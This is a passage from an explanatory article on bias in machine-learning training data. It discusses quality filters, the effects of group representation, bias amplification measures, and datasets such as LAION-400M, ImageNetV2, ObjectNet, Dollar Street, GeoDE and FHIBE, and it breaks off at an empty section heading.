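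Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. School newspapers are useful for this because they contain similar kinds of writing from places with known incomes and education levels. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas tended to score higher.

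The individual effects were modest. With other factors held constant, a school's average score was about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the urban share of the county's population was 14 percentage points larger. Together, the factors in the analysis explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

An article's subject mattered much more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. The comparison between schools didn't adjust for subject, so some of the gap between areas may come from what students write about rather than how they write.

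The scores also bore little relation to other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between news sites that fact-checkers rate reliable and those they rate unreliable. On essays for an English-language exam, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning non-fiction.

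Lucy and colleagues found similar preferences for certain subjects among adults' websites. With a filter like GPT-3's, keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages retained 38% of those by people who called themselves correspondents. Discarding only the lowest-scoring tenth removed 33% of pages by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average. Most filters favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors.

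A filter's results depend on its method as well as its examples of good writing. Lucy and colleagues tested two filters that both used Wikipedia as the example. One was a classifier like GPT-3's, and the other measured how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia could predict each page. The two filters' rankings of topics had a correlation of only 0.38.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that such crude filters can still improve a model because they discard poor text, and that the pages they keep don't particularly resemble the high-quality examples. Some of the classifiers had also learned irrelevant cues, such as length. If most of the benefit comes from removing the worst pages, a lenient cut-off might keep more kinds of writing with little loss in model quality, although the best cut-off also depends on how much computing power is available for training.

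### Newer filters and dialect

Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer, model-based filters for language, toxicity and quality. They ran the filters on web pages that the dialect classifier had assigned to either African American or White mainstream English with a score of at least 0.8. Thirteen of the filters gave lower average scores to the pages assigned to African American English.

This result is weaker than it sounds. When native speakers checked C4 pages with scores that high, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. If the test pages were similar, many were lists of names or search terms, which a good filter should remove. The pages assigned to African American English were also shorter on average, and many quality filters give shorter pages lower scores.

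A second test used more dependable examples of African American English, including rap lyrics, tweets and transcripts of recorded conversations. Eleven of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the transcripts. But this test compared only sources of African American English, so it doesn't show how the filters would treat similar conversations in other dialects.

The dialect classifier labels about 0.03% of FineWeb's pages as African American English, but only 0.0009% of the pages in FineWeb-Edu, the subset kept by a strict educational filter. The classifier's errors make both numbers doubtful, but Penedo and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. A model trained on FineWeb predicted tweets in African American English better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu. Some of that gap must come from the filter's effect on informal writing in general.

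Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. Most of the filters they tested were relatively unlikely to remove transcripts of everyday speech, but such transcripts are rare on the web.

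## How skewed data changes what models do

Skewed data can affect a model in three ways. If a dataset has too few examples of a group, the model may make more mistakes on that group, which is one explanation for the errors on darker-skinned women reported in *Gender Shades*. A model may also copy association bias, in which a group appears with some attribute, such as crime or an occupation, more often than its share of the data predicts. Finally, training may make an association stronger in the model's output than in the data, which is called bias amplification.

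### When more examples of a group help

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a scaling law for the error that a model makes on one group:

error on group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The first term shrinks only as the group's own examples increase, while the second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whichever group the new examples come from. The last term, δ, is a floor that more data of the same kind will not lower. The other letters are constants, which Rolf and colleagues estimated for each group by training models on many subsets of five datasets.

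In one dataset, a model classified pictures of animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars) by whether the subject travels by air or by land. For animals, σ was 1.9, p was 0.47, δ was 0.001 and the second term was practically zero. The law gives an error rate on animals of about 14% with 1,000 animal pictures and about 10% with 2,000. Extra pictures of vehicles would make practically no difference to that rate.

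Another model had to predict the star rating, from 1 to 5, that went with a book review. For reviews of history books, σ was 0.16, p was 0.074, τ was 2.5, q was 0.37 and δ was 0.41. With 5,000 history reviews and 20,000 fantasy reviews, the average error on history books, in stars, is

0.16² × 5,000^(−0.074) + 2.5² × 25,000^(−0.37) + 0.41 ≈ 0.014 + 0.147 + 0.41 = 0.571

Doubling the number of history reviews hardly helps unless the dataset also grows, and then fantasy reviews would help just as much:

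| Training reviews | Error on history books |
|---|---|
| 5,000 history and 20,000 fantasy | 0.571 |
| 10,000 history and 15,000 fantasy | 0.570 |
| 10,000 history and 20,000 fantasy | 0.561 |
| 5,000 history and 25,000 fantasy | 0.561 |

Presumably people praise and complain about both kinds of book in much the same words.

These calculations illustrate two kinds of behaviour and are not forecasts. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different constants can fit the same results. They also tried using a small pilot sample and the law to plan a new dataset of 20,000 reviews. Across ten pilots, the recommended share for one of the two genres ranged from almost nothing to 14%.

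The law also has a consequence for the choice between a proportionate sample and equal numbers from each group. Suppose the constants are the same for every group, and γ_g is a group's share of the population. The training mix with the lowest overall error then gives each group a share proportional to

γ_g^(1/(p+1))

If p is 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up about 19% of the training data. So even a developer who cares only about the overall error should over-sample small groups, though not to equal numbers. In the experiments, the overall error changed little across a wide range of mixes, while errors on individual groups changed a lot. In the one with animals and vehicles, the overall error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures.

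### Varying the mix of patients

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues tested how the proportion of women in the training data affects a model's performance for each sex. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and trained networks to detect 14 conditions, such as pneumonia and hernia. Women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. They kept the total number of images fixed and balanced the number of cases of each disease between men and women, so that only the mix of sexes varied. They ran the experiment 20 times with different random splits and measured AUC separately for men and women.

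Networks trained on X-rays of only one sex did worse on the other. Even when a sex made up 25% of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Raising its share from 50% to 100% doubled the number of images of that sex but brought no significant improvement. The same tendency appeared with two other network designs and with a second collection of 224,316 X-rays.

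Sex might matter here for physical reasons. *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, a study of COVID-19 screening, mentions differences in body size and breast tissue, which can change a patient's posture or produce features that look like signs of disease.

Elsewhere, the mix of groups has mattered much less. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on random parts of three datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They then retrained each model's last layer on 11 sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Over that range, accuracy on the group rose by 0 to 14 percentage points, depending on the group. The X-ray model was as accurate on older patients when retraining included none of them as when it included only them, but the skin model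 was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when retraining included none of them.

The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from more data. X-rays of patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the data in the first round of training, yet adding more of them in the second did not help. Groups on which the model performed badly did not reliably benefit from more examples either.

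A better predictor was how differently the model represented two groups internally. Alloula and colleagues took the list of numbers that the network computes for each input just before its final answer, and compared these lists for people with the same diagnosis in different groups, using the total variation distance. If the lists overlap almost completely, a rule that works for one group will work for the other. Suppose the distance is at most ε and the diagnosis is equally common in both groups. Two versions of the last layer, trained on different mixes, can then differ in their accuracy on either group by no more than

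2ε + the difference in their overall accuracy

If ε is 0.05 and the overall accuracies differ by half a point, the limit is 10.5 points. That is too loose to be very useful in practice, but in the experiments, too, groups that the model separated more clearly tended to be more sensitive to the mix.

In a test with handwritten digits, a network had to tell odd digits from even ones, and each digit was coloured red or green. The network represented the two colours almost identically, and its accuracy on red digits barely depended on how many red digits it had trained on. It separated low digits from high ones more clearly, and its accuracy on either group dropped sharply as that group became scarce in the training data.

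Alloula and colleagues found the same pattern in two recent radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on over a million images. When they adapted these models to a new task, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing by view or type of procedure raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points.

These results are compatible with those of Larrazabal and colleagues, who trained the whole network. Most of the experiments by Alloula and colleagues changed only the last layer of a network that had already trained on both sexes. When they trained whole networks, the effects were up to ten times as steep. A hospital that adapts an existing model may therefore gain little by balancing its own X-rays by sex, but the original developer may still have needed to include women. Broad categories can also hide differences. A model may be insensitive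 to the mix of White and non-White patients and still do badly on one group within "non-White".

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

To study the associations that models copy from their training data, researchers need to know who appears in the images and which words accompany them. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, published in October 2025, Leander Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in nearly all of that dataset, using 376 million image–text pairs downloaded in 2022.

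A detection program drew 276,824,258 boxes around people. One person checked 200 images and found that the boxes were correct in 82.5%, that the program had drawn a box around something that wasn't a person in 10%, and that it had missed someone in 7.5%. The researchers dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million images.

To label gender, they had three vision-language models sort 3 million of the boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They trained a classifier on 100,000 boxes on which all three models agreed (two were enough for some of the "mixed" boxes), then used it to label the whole collection. The classifier scored 97.2% on held-out boxes chosen in the same way, and 95% and 90% on two outside datasets. The first score probably overstates its accuracy, because boxes on which the models agree are likely to be easy to label.

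Race was harder to label. The researchers searched the captions for words linked to each of seven groups, such as the names of countries, and again kept only the boxes on which all three models agreed. The resulting classifier scored 87.4% on held-out boxes. Two people also labelled 648 images. Cohen's kappa was 0.64 between the people and the classifier and 0.65 between the two people, so the classifier agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other.

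Men accounted for about 42% of the boxes and women for 35%. About 28% of the people appeared White, roughly four times as many as appeared Black, and more than half of the boxes had no clear race label.

Girrbach and colleagues then looked for 63 crime-related words in the captions. They compared each group's share of the images with such captions to its share of the whole collection, leaving out images with mixed or unclear labels:

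| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as common among these images as in the whole collection. Excluding neutral captions, 33% of captions for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for people labelled Middle Eastern.

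When a caption contains a crime word, the person pictured may be a victim, a lawyer or a police officer rather than the accused. The race labels could also exaggerate some of the differences. The race classifier learned the "Middle Eastern" label partly from images whose captions mention the region, many of which may be news photographs. If it learned to rely on uniforms or ruined buildings, it would label more people in crime and war pictures as Middle Eastern. Girrbach and colleagues found that the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. But such errors seem unlikely to explain all of a threefold difference.

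They also looked for themes in 200 million descriptions of individual people that a vision-language model had written. The themes most strongly linked to Middle Eastern men included Islam, firearms and the military. Those for White women included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers, and those for Black women included gymnastics, skin care and poverty. Some of these links may come from the model that wrote the descriptions, although the researchers found that it used few crime words and a mostly positive tone.

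### Predicting a model's associations from its data

Girrbach and colleagues used these labels to test whether associations in the data reappear in models. They started with two lists of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept the words that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. This left 2,261 words in the larger list. For each word, they took the images that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women.

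They then measured the associations of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. From CLIP's similarity scores, they calculated its bias for a word c as

d(c) = (average similarity of c to pictures of women − average similarity of c to pictures of men) / standard deviation of all these similarities

The researchers prompted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with phrases such as "a picture of a sailor" until they had 100 images per word, each showing one person of recognisable gender. They then calculated the share that showed women.

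The bias in the data predicted the bias in the models fairly well. R², the fraction of the variation between words that a straight line accounts for, was 0.71 for one CLIP model with test pictures from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other sources. It was 0.64 and 0.63 for two versions of Stable Diffusion. Results for 12 CLIP models were similar, though the fit was weaker with the smaller list of words, which includes more general terms. The researchers summarise this by saying that 60% to 70% of gender bias can be predicted from the data. Their results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White.

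The summary is easy to misread as meaning that the data cause 60% to 70% of the bias. R² measures how well the data predict the differences between words, not how large the model's bias is. Suppose women make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the pictures for three occupations:

| Women in the model's pictures | R² | What the model has done |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 50%, 70% | 1 | Copied the data |
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 1 | Doubled every imbalance |
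| 10%, 30%, 50% | 1 | Shifted every occupation towards men |

R² is perfect in all three cases, so it can't show whether training has strengthened an association. The unexplained 30% to 40% doesn't measure amplification either. A share calculated from 100 pictures can be off by ten percentage points by chance, and such random errors lower R². Indirect links also matter, because a word may rarely appear with pictures of women but often appear alongside other words that do.

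The correlation also doesn't prove that these particular captions produced the model's associations. Any large web collection would probably link nurses with women, so a model trained on a different collection might match these captions nearly as well. The two versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, were trained on parts of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change the share of women in the pictures for some occupations, retrain the same model and see whether its associations changed. The data are still by far the most likely source, since a network starts with random settings and has to learn its associations.

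### How training strengthens an association

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) were the first to measure bias amplification in models that predict several linked labels at once. One of their models labeled both the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. For each activity, they compared the shares of men and women in the training labels with those in the model's predictions for new images. Amplification is the majority gender's predicted share minus its training share.

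Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training images but only 16% in the predictions. The women's share rose from 67% to 84%, an amplification of 0.17. Amplification averaged 0.050 over 212 activities, and 0.072 over those in which one gender made up at least 70% of the people. A second model, which named the objects in COCO photographs, had an average amplification of 0.036 over 66 kinds of object.

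A model can amplify a bias simply by maximizing its accuracy. Suppose 67% of the cooks in a set of photographs are women, and the cook's gender is clear in only half of the photographs, whether the cook is a man or a woman. For the unclear half, the most accurate strategy is to predict "woman" every time, which is right 67% of the time. The model then labels as men only those who are clearly visible, which is half of 33%, or about 16% of all the cooks. This is only an illustration, but it comes very close to the real result. Better evidence in the images, such as clearer views of the cook, would reduce this kind of amplification without changing the mix of people.

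### Which prediction is at fault

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several problems with the original measure. Men make up 71% of the people in COCO but only 56% of those pictured with ovens, so ovens are associated with women. But the measure counts ovens as a male object because men are still the majority of people pictured with them. When the model strengthened the association with women by predicting even fewer men near ovens, the measure recorded a 0.10 reduction in bias.

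The original measure also combines two different errors. A model may see a woman and wrongly conclude that she is painting, or see someone painting and wrongly conclude that it is a woman. Wang and Russakovsky measure the two separately:

person to activity: Δ = P(model predicts painting | woman) − P(painting | woman)

activity to person: Δ = P(model predicts woman | painting) − P(woman | painting)

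The score in each direction is the average of Δ over all pairs of a group and an activity. Δ keeps its sign if the pair is more common in the training data than chance would predict, and its sign is reversed otherwise. For example, suppose 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting, and a model predicts painting for 36 of the women and 10 of the men. Δ is the predicted rate minus the actual rate, which is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 for women and 0 for men. The amplification from person to activity is the average of the two, 0.075.

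Measuring errors in predicting gender separately from errors in predicting objects can change the diagnosis of a model's bias. In COCO, men made up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards but 83% in the model's predictions. The error was in predicting gender, since the model labelled 78% of the people who were actually with keyboards as men. It predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of the images of men, compared with the true 0.32%.

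An experiment with hidden people supports the idea that models fall back on guessing. Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in the images, trained new models and measured amplification in each direction:

| People in the images | Original measure | Person to object | Object to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Roughly covered | 0.014 | −0.004 | 0.043 |
| Fully covered | 0.019 | −0.005 | 0.049 |

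When less of the person was visible, the models relied more on objects to predict gender. This increase over the uncovered images is clearer than the difference between the two kinds of cover, which is within the margin of error.

Much of the average amplification in the original COCO results arose because the model of Zhao and colleagues labelled too many people as men, 75.6% when the true figure was 71.2%. Most of the objects appeared more often with men, so the extra male labels raised their amplification scores. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the model's cut-off so that it predicted the right overall number of men, average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The average can be near zero even with strong amplification for some objects, if others move the opposite way.

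Bias amplification scores also vary by chance. Two training runs with different random starting points can be equally accurate but amplify bias to different degrees. In tests on celebrity photographs, Wang and Russakovsky could not rank three network designs by amplification because the ranges from five runs overlapped. But changing the ratio of common attribute pairs, such as young women, to rare ones, such as young men, made a larger difference than chance could explain, which is experimental evidence that the data affect amplification. Of the 48 recent fairness papers Wang and Russakovsky surveyed, 25 gave results without any margin of error.

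A bias amplification score of zero doesn't mean that a model is fair, because a model that exactly copies a biased dataset amplifies nothing. The score also depends on the reference it is measured against. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model choose pronouns to go with occupations and compared the same choices with three references. Amplification was 0.137 compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 compared with English Wikipedia and −0.125 compared with US employment statistics.

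The directional measure can also miss bias that a model introduces when its dataset is balanced. Suppose half the women and half the men in a dataset are painting, and a model predicts painting for 60% of the women and 40% of the men. Painting is no more common among either group than chance would predict, so the measure reverses the signs of both errors, and +0.10 and −0.10 still cancel to give a score of zero. *DPA* (2024) proposes another measure for balanced datasets, and *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends directional measurement to captioning models.

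### Whether a larger collection helps

Researchers disagree about whether larger web collections reduce social bias. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), Abeba Birhane and colleagues compared CLIP models of the same design, some trained on LAION-400M and others on the 2 billion English image-text pairs of LAION-2B. Using portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset, they repeated a test from OpenAI's original CLIP paper in which a model picks the label that best fits each face.

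According to Girrbach and colleagues, 2024 work by Birhane's group found that larger datasets can amplify harmful stereotypes, such as labelling Black and Latino men "criminal". They also cite a 2025 study by Al Sahili and colleagues, which found stronger gender and racial skews with 2 billion pairs than with 400 million and suggested that the make-up of the data matters more than its size.

Other evidence suggests that larger datasets can help. Rolf and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply gathering more data reduced some unequal outcomes. Versions of CLIP trained on more data also did better on the disability objects that Massiceti and colleagues tested, though still worse than on everyday objects.

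Both sets of results could be right, because they concern different ways in which data affects a model. If a collection grows fivefold and its make-up stays the same, every group has five times as many examples. The scaling law, with the constants for animal pictures, predicts that the error would fall by about half. But the share of men among the pictures captioned "criminal" would not change, so the extra data should not weaken a model's association between men and that word, and the model might learn it more reliably. Stable Diffusion's associations matched the shares in LAION-400M about as well as CLIP's did, even though Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of a much larger collection. This suggests that those shares changed little as the collection grew.

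However, the comparisons between 400 million and 2 billion pairs don't isolate the effect of size. The two collections may also differ in make-up, and there were too few models of each design to tell a real difference from the chance variation that Wang and Russakovsky found between training runs. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compares CLIP models trained on a wider range of collections and concludes that the choice of training data predicts a model's bias. These collections include one that OpenAI gathered and about 900 million LAION pairs selected for attractive images. To separate size from make-up, researchers could draw random subsets of different sizes from one collection and train the same model several times on each.

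## What better collection has achieved

Several teams have tried to reduce bias by collecting better training data, and have measured the results. Many of the gains are real, but the headline figures tend to overstate them because every new dataset also has its own recognisable characteristics.

### Repeating ImageNet's collection

A modest test of collection is whether careful people who follow the same procedure get the same dataset. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 images. They used similar searches to find Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then checked the labels under the original instructions.

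"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing models on a new test set, collected by following ImageNet's original process closely. Every model did worse on the new set than on the original, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress at the time.

One suspect was the "creeping overfitting" that Torralba and Efros had warned about, in which researchers gradually tune their models to a popular test. If this were the cause, recent models should have lost much of their lead on the new images. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

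new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that gained one point of accuracy on the old test gained slightly more than one on the new test. Chance could explain only about a point of the drop in accuracy from the old test to the new one, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

They had tried to prevent this by matching the new images to ImageNet's on selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed the labelled object. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching had gone wrong because about ten workers per image give only a rough estimate of this frequency.

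In their analogy, someone has a pile of two-headed coins and wants to find matching coins in a pile of ordinary ones. They flip every coin ten times and keep the ordinary coins that land heads each time. About one in 1,024 will pass. Its results match a two-headed coin's perfectly, but on the next ten flips it will land heads about half the time. The raw Flickr pictures were likewise worse on average than ImageNet's, which workers had already filtered, so a Flickr picture with a high score was more likely than an ImageNet one to have got it by luck.

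In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that the new dataset ends up as a mixture. With n workers per image, a fraction

n / (n + α + β)

has the intended spread of selection frequencies, and the rest has the spread of the raw Flickr pool. The constants α and β describe that pool. If both are 2, ten workers give a mixture that is 71% right, and forty workers give one that is 91% right. No finite number of workers removes the error completely.

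The team then had 40 workers judge each image. On average, 85.2% of them accepted the label of an ImageNet image, and 80.7% accepted the label of an ImageNetV2 image. Adjusting for this difference cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 percentage points to 5.7. Two methods of correcting for the remaining noise cut it further, one to 4.6 points and the other to 3.6 (±1.5).

Most of the drop was therefore an unintended result of how the team chose the new images. This is reassuring about the models but less so about dataset building, since a small flaw in one filtering step lowered every score by about eight points. Even a perfect repeat would have lacked whatever is missing from Flickr.

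### Controlling how people take the pictures

Photographs on the web mostly show chairs upright and in rooms where one expects a chair. To avoid such patterns, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* by paying 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes under random instructions. Instructions on a phone app might be to photograph a chair on its side in the bathroom, from above. The app selected randomly from four kinds of room, three camera angles and 50 rotations, and used an animated box to show the pose.

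The workers sent in 95,824 pictures of 313 kinds of object, and the team kept 50,000. Many of the rejects were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who didn't have the object. Each picture took about a minute and a half, and pay averaged $10 an hour, or about 25 cents a picture. If workers were paid at that rate for every picture, including the rejects, wages came to about 48 cents per picture kept.

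Six networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on the same 113 kinds of object in ImageNet. In a preliminary check, people named the objects correctly about 95% of the time.

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of ObjectNet's pictures show several objects, while the networks have to name only one. When he gave the networks the object by itself, he recovered around 10% to 15% of the performance loss reported in the original study, but still found a drastic drop in performance.

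It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the unusual rooms, angles and poses. For each kind of object, Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings from best to worst for one network, then averaged the rankings over all objects. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms and for camera angles, and about 20 points for rotations.

This method would show a gap even if the settings made no difference. Each kind of object has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. The network was right 29% of the time overall. If it had been equally accurate in every room, chance would still have put its best and worst rooms about 15 points apart for a typical object, because each room has so few pictures. The problem is worse for rotations, which have about three pictures each. An upside-down chair is probably harder to recognize than an upright one, but these figures don't establish that.

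There is better evidence that the unfamiliar style of the photographs does not fully explain ObjectNet's difficulty. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network with eight ObjectNet pictures per category, accuracy rose only from 29% to 39%, whereas retraining with eight pictures per category had raised it by about 37 points on 11 other datasets. With 64 pictures per category, accuracy on ObjectNet reached 50%. The experiment was a one-off. The dataset's terms forbid training on it, to keep it a fair test, so nobody can use it to find out whether controlled photographs would make a better training set.

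### Photographs from more homes

Controlling the pose does not add the countries and households that a collection leaves out. Dollar Street, the collection behind some of the earlier results on household income, began as a project of Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that sent photographers into people's homes. In *The Dollar Street Dataset*, Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues turned it into a machine-learning dataset of 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries. The households' monthly incomes, adjusted for the cost of living, range from $26.99 to $19,671.

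The photographers spent up to a day in each home and worked through a list of up to 289 topics, such as toothbrushes and favourite shoes. Gapminder paid the photographers but not the families, because it didn't want anyone to pay for access to a home. Photographers could offer a small gift, such as a family portrait. The families signed consent forms and can have their pictures removed.

The images are spread fairly evenly over incomes up to $6,400 a month, which is rare, but unevenly over countries. India has 4,704 images, Canada has 45, and Australia has none.

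Gaviria Rojas and colleagues report that training on Dollar Street improved classification by as much as 65%, with the largest gains for items from poorer homes. MLCommons, the industry group that maintains the dataset, puts the improvement for lower-income households at 50%. According to IEEE Spectrum, existing systems correctly identified items from lower-income countries as little as 20% of the time.

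When a model improves on Dollar Street's own images, some of the gain may come from learning how the collection is labelled. If a family cleans its teeth with its fingers, for example, a picture of a hand is tagged "toothbrush". A model can't learn that from ImageNet, and learning it may not help with anything else. When Nwatu and colleagues relabelled the collection, the object in the picture didn't match the original topic in about 38% of cases.

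They also tried describing each picture by function, for example "object that provides a place to sleep" instead of "bed". This narrowed CLIP's performance gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of six points, without new photographs or training. Part of the gap therefore comes from the labels dataset makers choose.

### What GeoDE's pictures added

For *GeoDE* (2023), Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues hired a company called Appen to have more than 4,500 people photograph objects around them, which was cheaper than sending out photographers. The dataset has 61,940 images of 40 kinds of object, such as stoves, houses and dustbins, split about evenly between Africa, Europe, West Asia, East Asia, South-East Asia, and Central and South America. Each image cost $1.08, or about $67,000 in all, not counting the researchers' time.

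To see whether the pictures helped, the team trained a simple classifier on 38,353 ImageNet images of the same kinds of object. They then trained another on the same number of images, but replaced 29,820 of them with pictures from GeoDE. The table gives the accuracy of each on held-out GeoDE images, in percent:

| Region of the test images | Trained on ImageNet only | Trained on ImageNet and GeoDE | Gain |
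|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 62.7 | 86.7 | 24.0 |
| East Asia | 63.3 | 86.4 | 23.1 |
| Central and South America | 68.6 | 89.1 | 20.5 |
| Europe | 69.9 | 90.0 | 20.1 |
| South-East Asia | 67.3 | 86.5 | 19.2 |
| West Asia | 69.4 | 88.2 | 18.8 |

The gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3. But accuracy on European pictures also rose by 20 points, even though ImageNet already had many European pictures. Most of the gain probably comes from how GeoDE's photographers took their pictures. They were instructed to photograph a single, well-lit object that filled at least a quarter of the frame with nothing in front of it, and the test pictures were taken under the same instructions.

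Ramaswamy and colleagues ran two further tests to address this problem. In one, they added GeoDE pictures from a single region and measured accuracy on that region and on Europe. Accuracy rose on both, but more on the region itself, so the pictures carry some information about the place.

The other test used Dollar Street's images of the 13 kinds of object that the two datasets share. Average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light fixtures and from 19% to 36% for cleaning equipment, but fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins and from 89% to 85% for stoves. This nine-point average gain is the more useful estimate of what GeoDE adds, because the test images come from a different dataset.

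GeoDE and Dollar Street were both built to show ordinary objects around the world, yet a classifier could tell their images apart with 96.1% accuracy, although some of that must come from the different objects they contain. Ramaswamy and colleagues also repeated Torralba and Efros's measurement of how much training images from one dataset are worth when a model is tested on another. On Dollar Street's test, it took 3,000 GeoDE images to do as well as 250 from Dollar Street, so each GeoDE image was worth about 0.08 of a Dollar Street image. On GeoDE's test, all 4,788 available Dollar Street images failed to match 250 from GeoDE, so each was worth less than about 0.05 of a GeoDE image. The team took this as a sign that GeoDE's images are more valuable. But both values are so low that they more clearly support the 2011 finding that images from the test's own source are worth far more than any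 others.

### Asking people before using their faces

Another problem is that hardly anyone pictured in a web-scale dataset agreed to be included. In November 2025, a team at Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built it.

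Companies that organise online work recruited the participants, who sent in photographs of themselves, including old ones, which made the clothes and settings more varied. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a face. Sony required the companies to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people photographed was 12 times that. Participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the money. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders, then checked every picture by hand.

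The rules also excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and the states of California, Illinois, Washington and Texas, according to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Participants had to pass a short English test.

Sony had asked for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but didn't get them. Of the images, 44.7% come from Africa and 40.6% from Asia and Oceania, compared with 4.4% from Europe and 4.2% from Latin America and the Caribbean. Older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented. FHIBE is skewed in nearly the opposite direction from usual, which makes it a good complement to older test sets. When the team divided people by age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone together, they got 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, too few to measure an error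 rate in most of them.

### What FHIBE revealed

Xiang and colleagues used the images to test existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and checking whether two pictures show the same person. The models' best results were more often for groups with younger people, lighter skin or Asian ancestry, and their worst were more often for groups with older people, darker skin or African ancestry. There were many exceptions. One face detector did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while another did best on a group of women of African ancestry.

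The detailed labels also suggest why models are less accurate for some groups. Three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", apparently because their hairstyles varied more from picture to picture. Models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. If the hairstyle explanation is right, a developer could fix the first problem by making the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces. Both explanations rest on statistical associations, so the developer would still need to test the fix.

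Models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but for lighter skin on FACET, a dataset of people whose images were collected without their consent. The researchers traced the disagreement to differences in pose and in how much of the body was visible. One of the models showed no significant difference in accuracy by skin tone on FHIBE images where most of the body was visible. A developer who audited a model on only one of the datasets could have tried to fix the wrong problem.

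General-purpose models also showed stereotypes. When a model called BLIP-2 was shown pictures that contained no evidence of a crime and asked what crime the person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use the pronoun "he".

Models probably perform better on FHIBE than they would on everyday photographs. Its subjects tend to stand near the camera, in the middle of the frame, and for many tasks models did better on it than on web-scraped test sets. This uniform framing is capture bias, which may be harder to avoid with consent because people know they are posing for a dataset.

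### The price of consent

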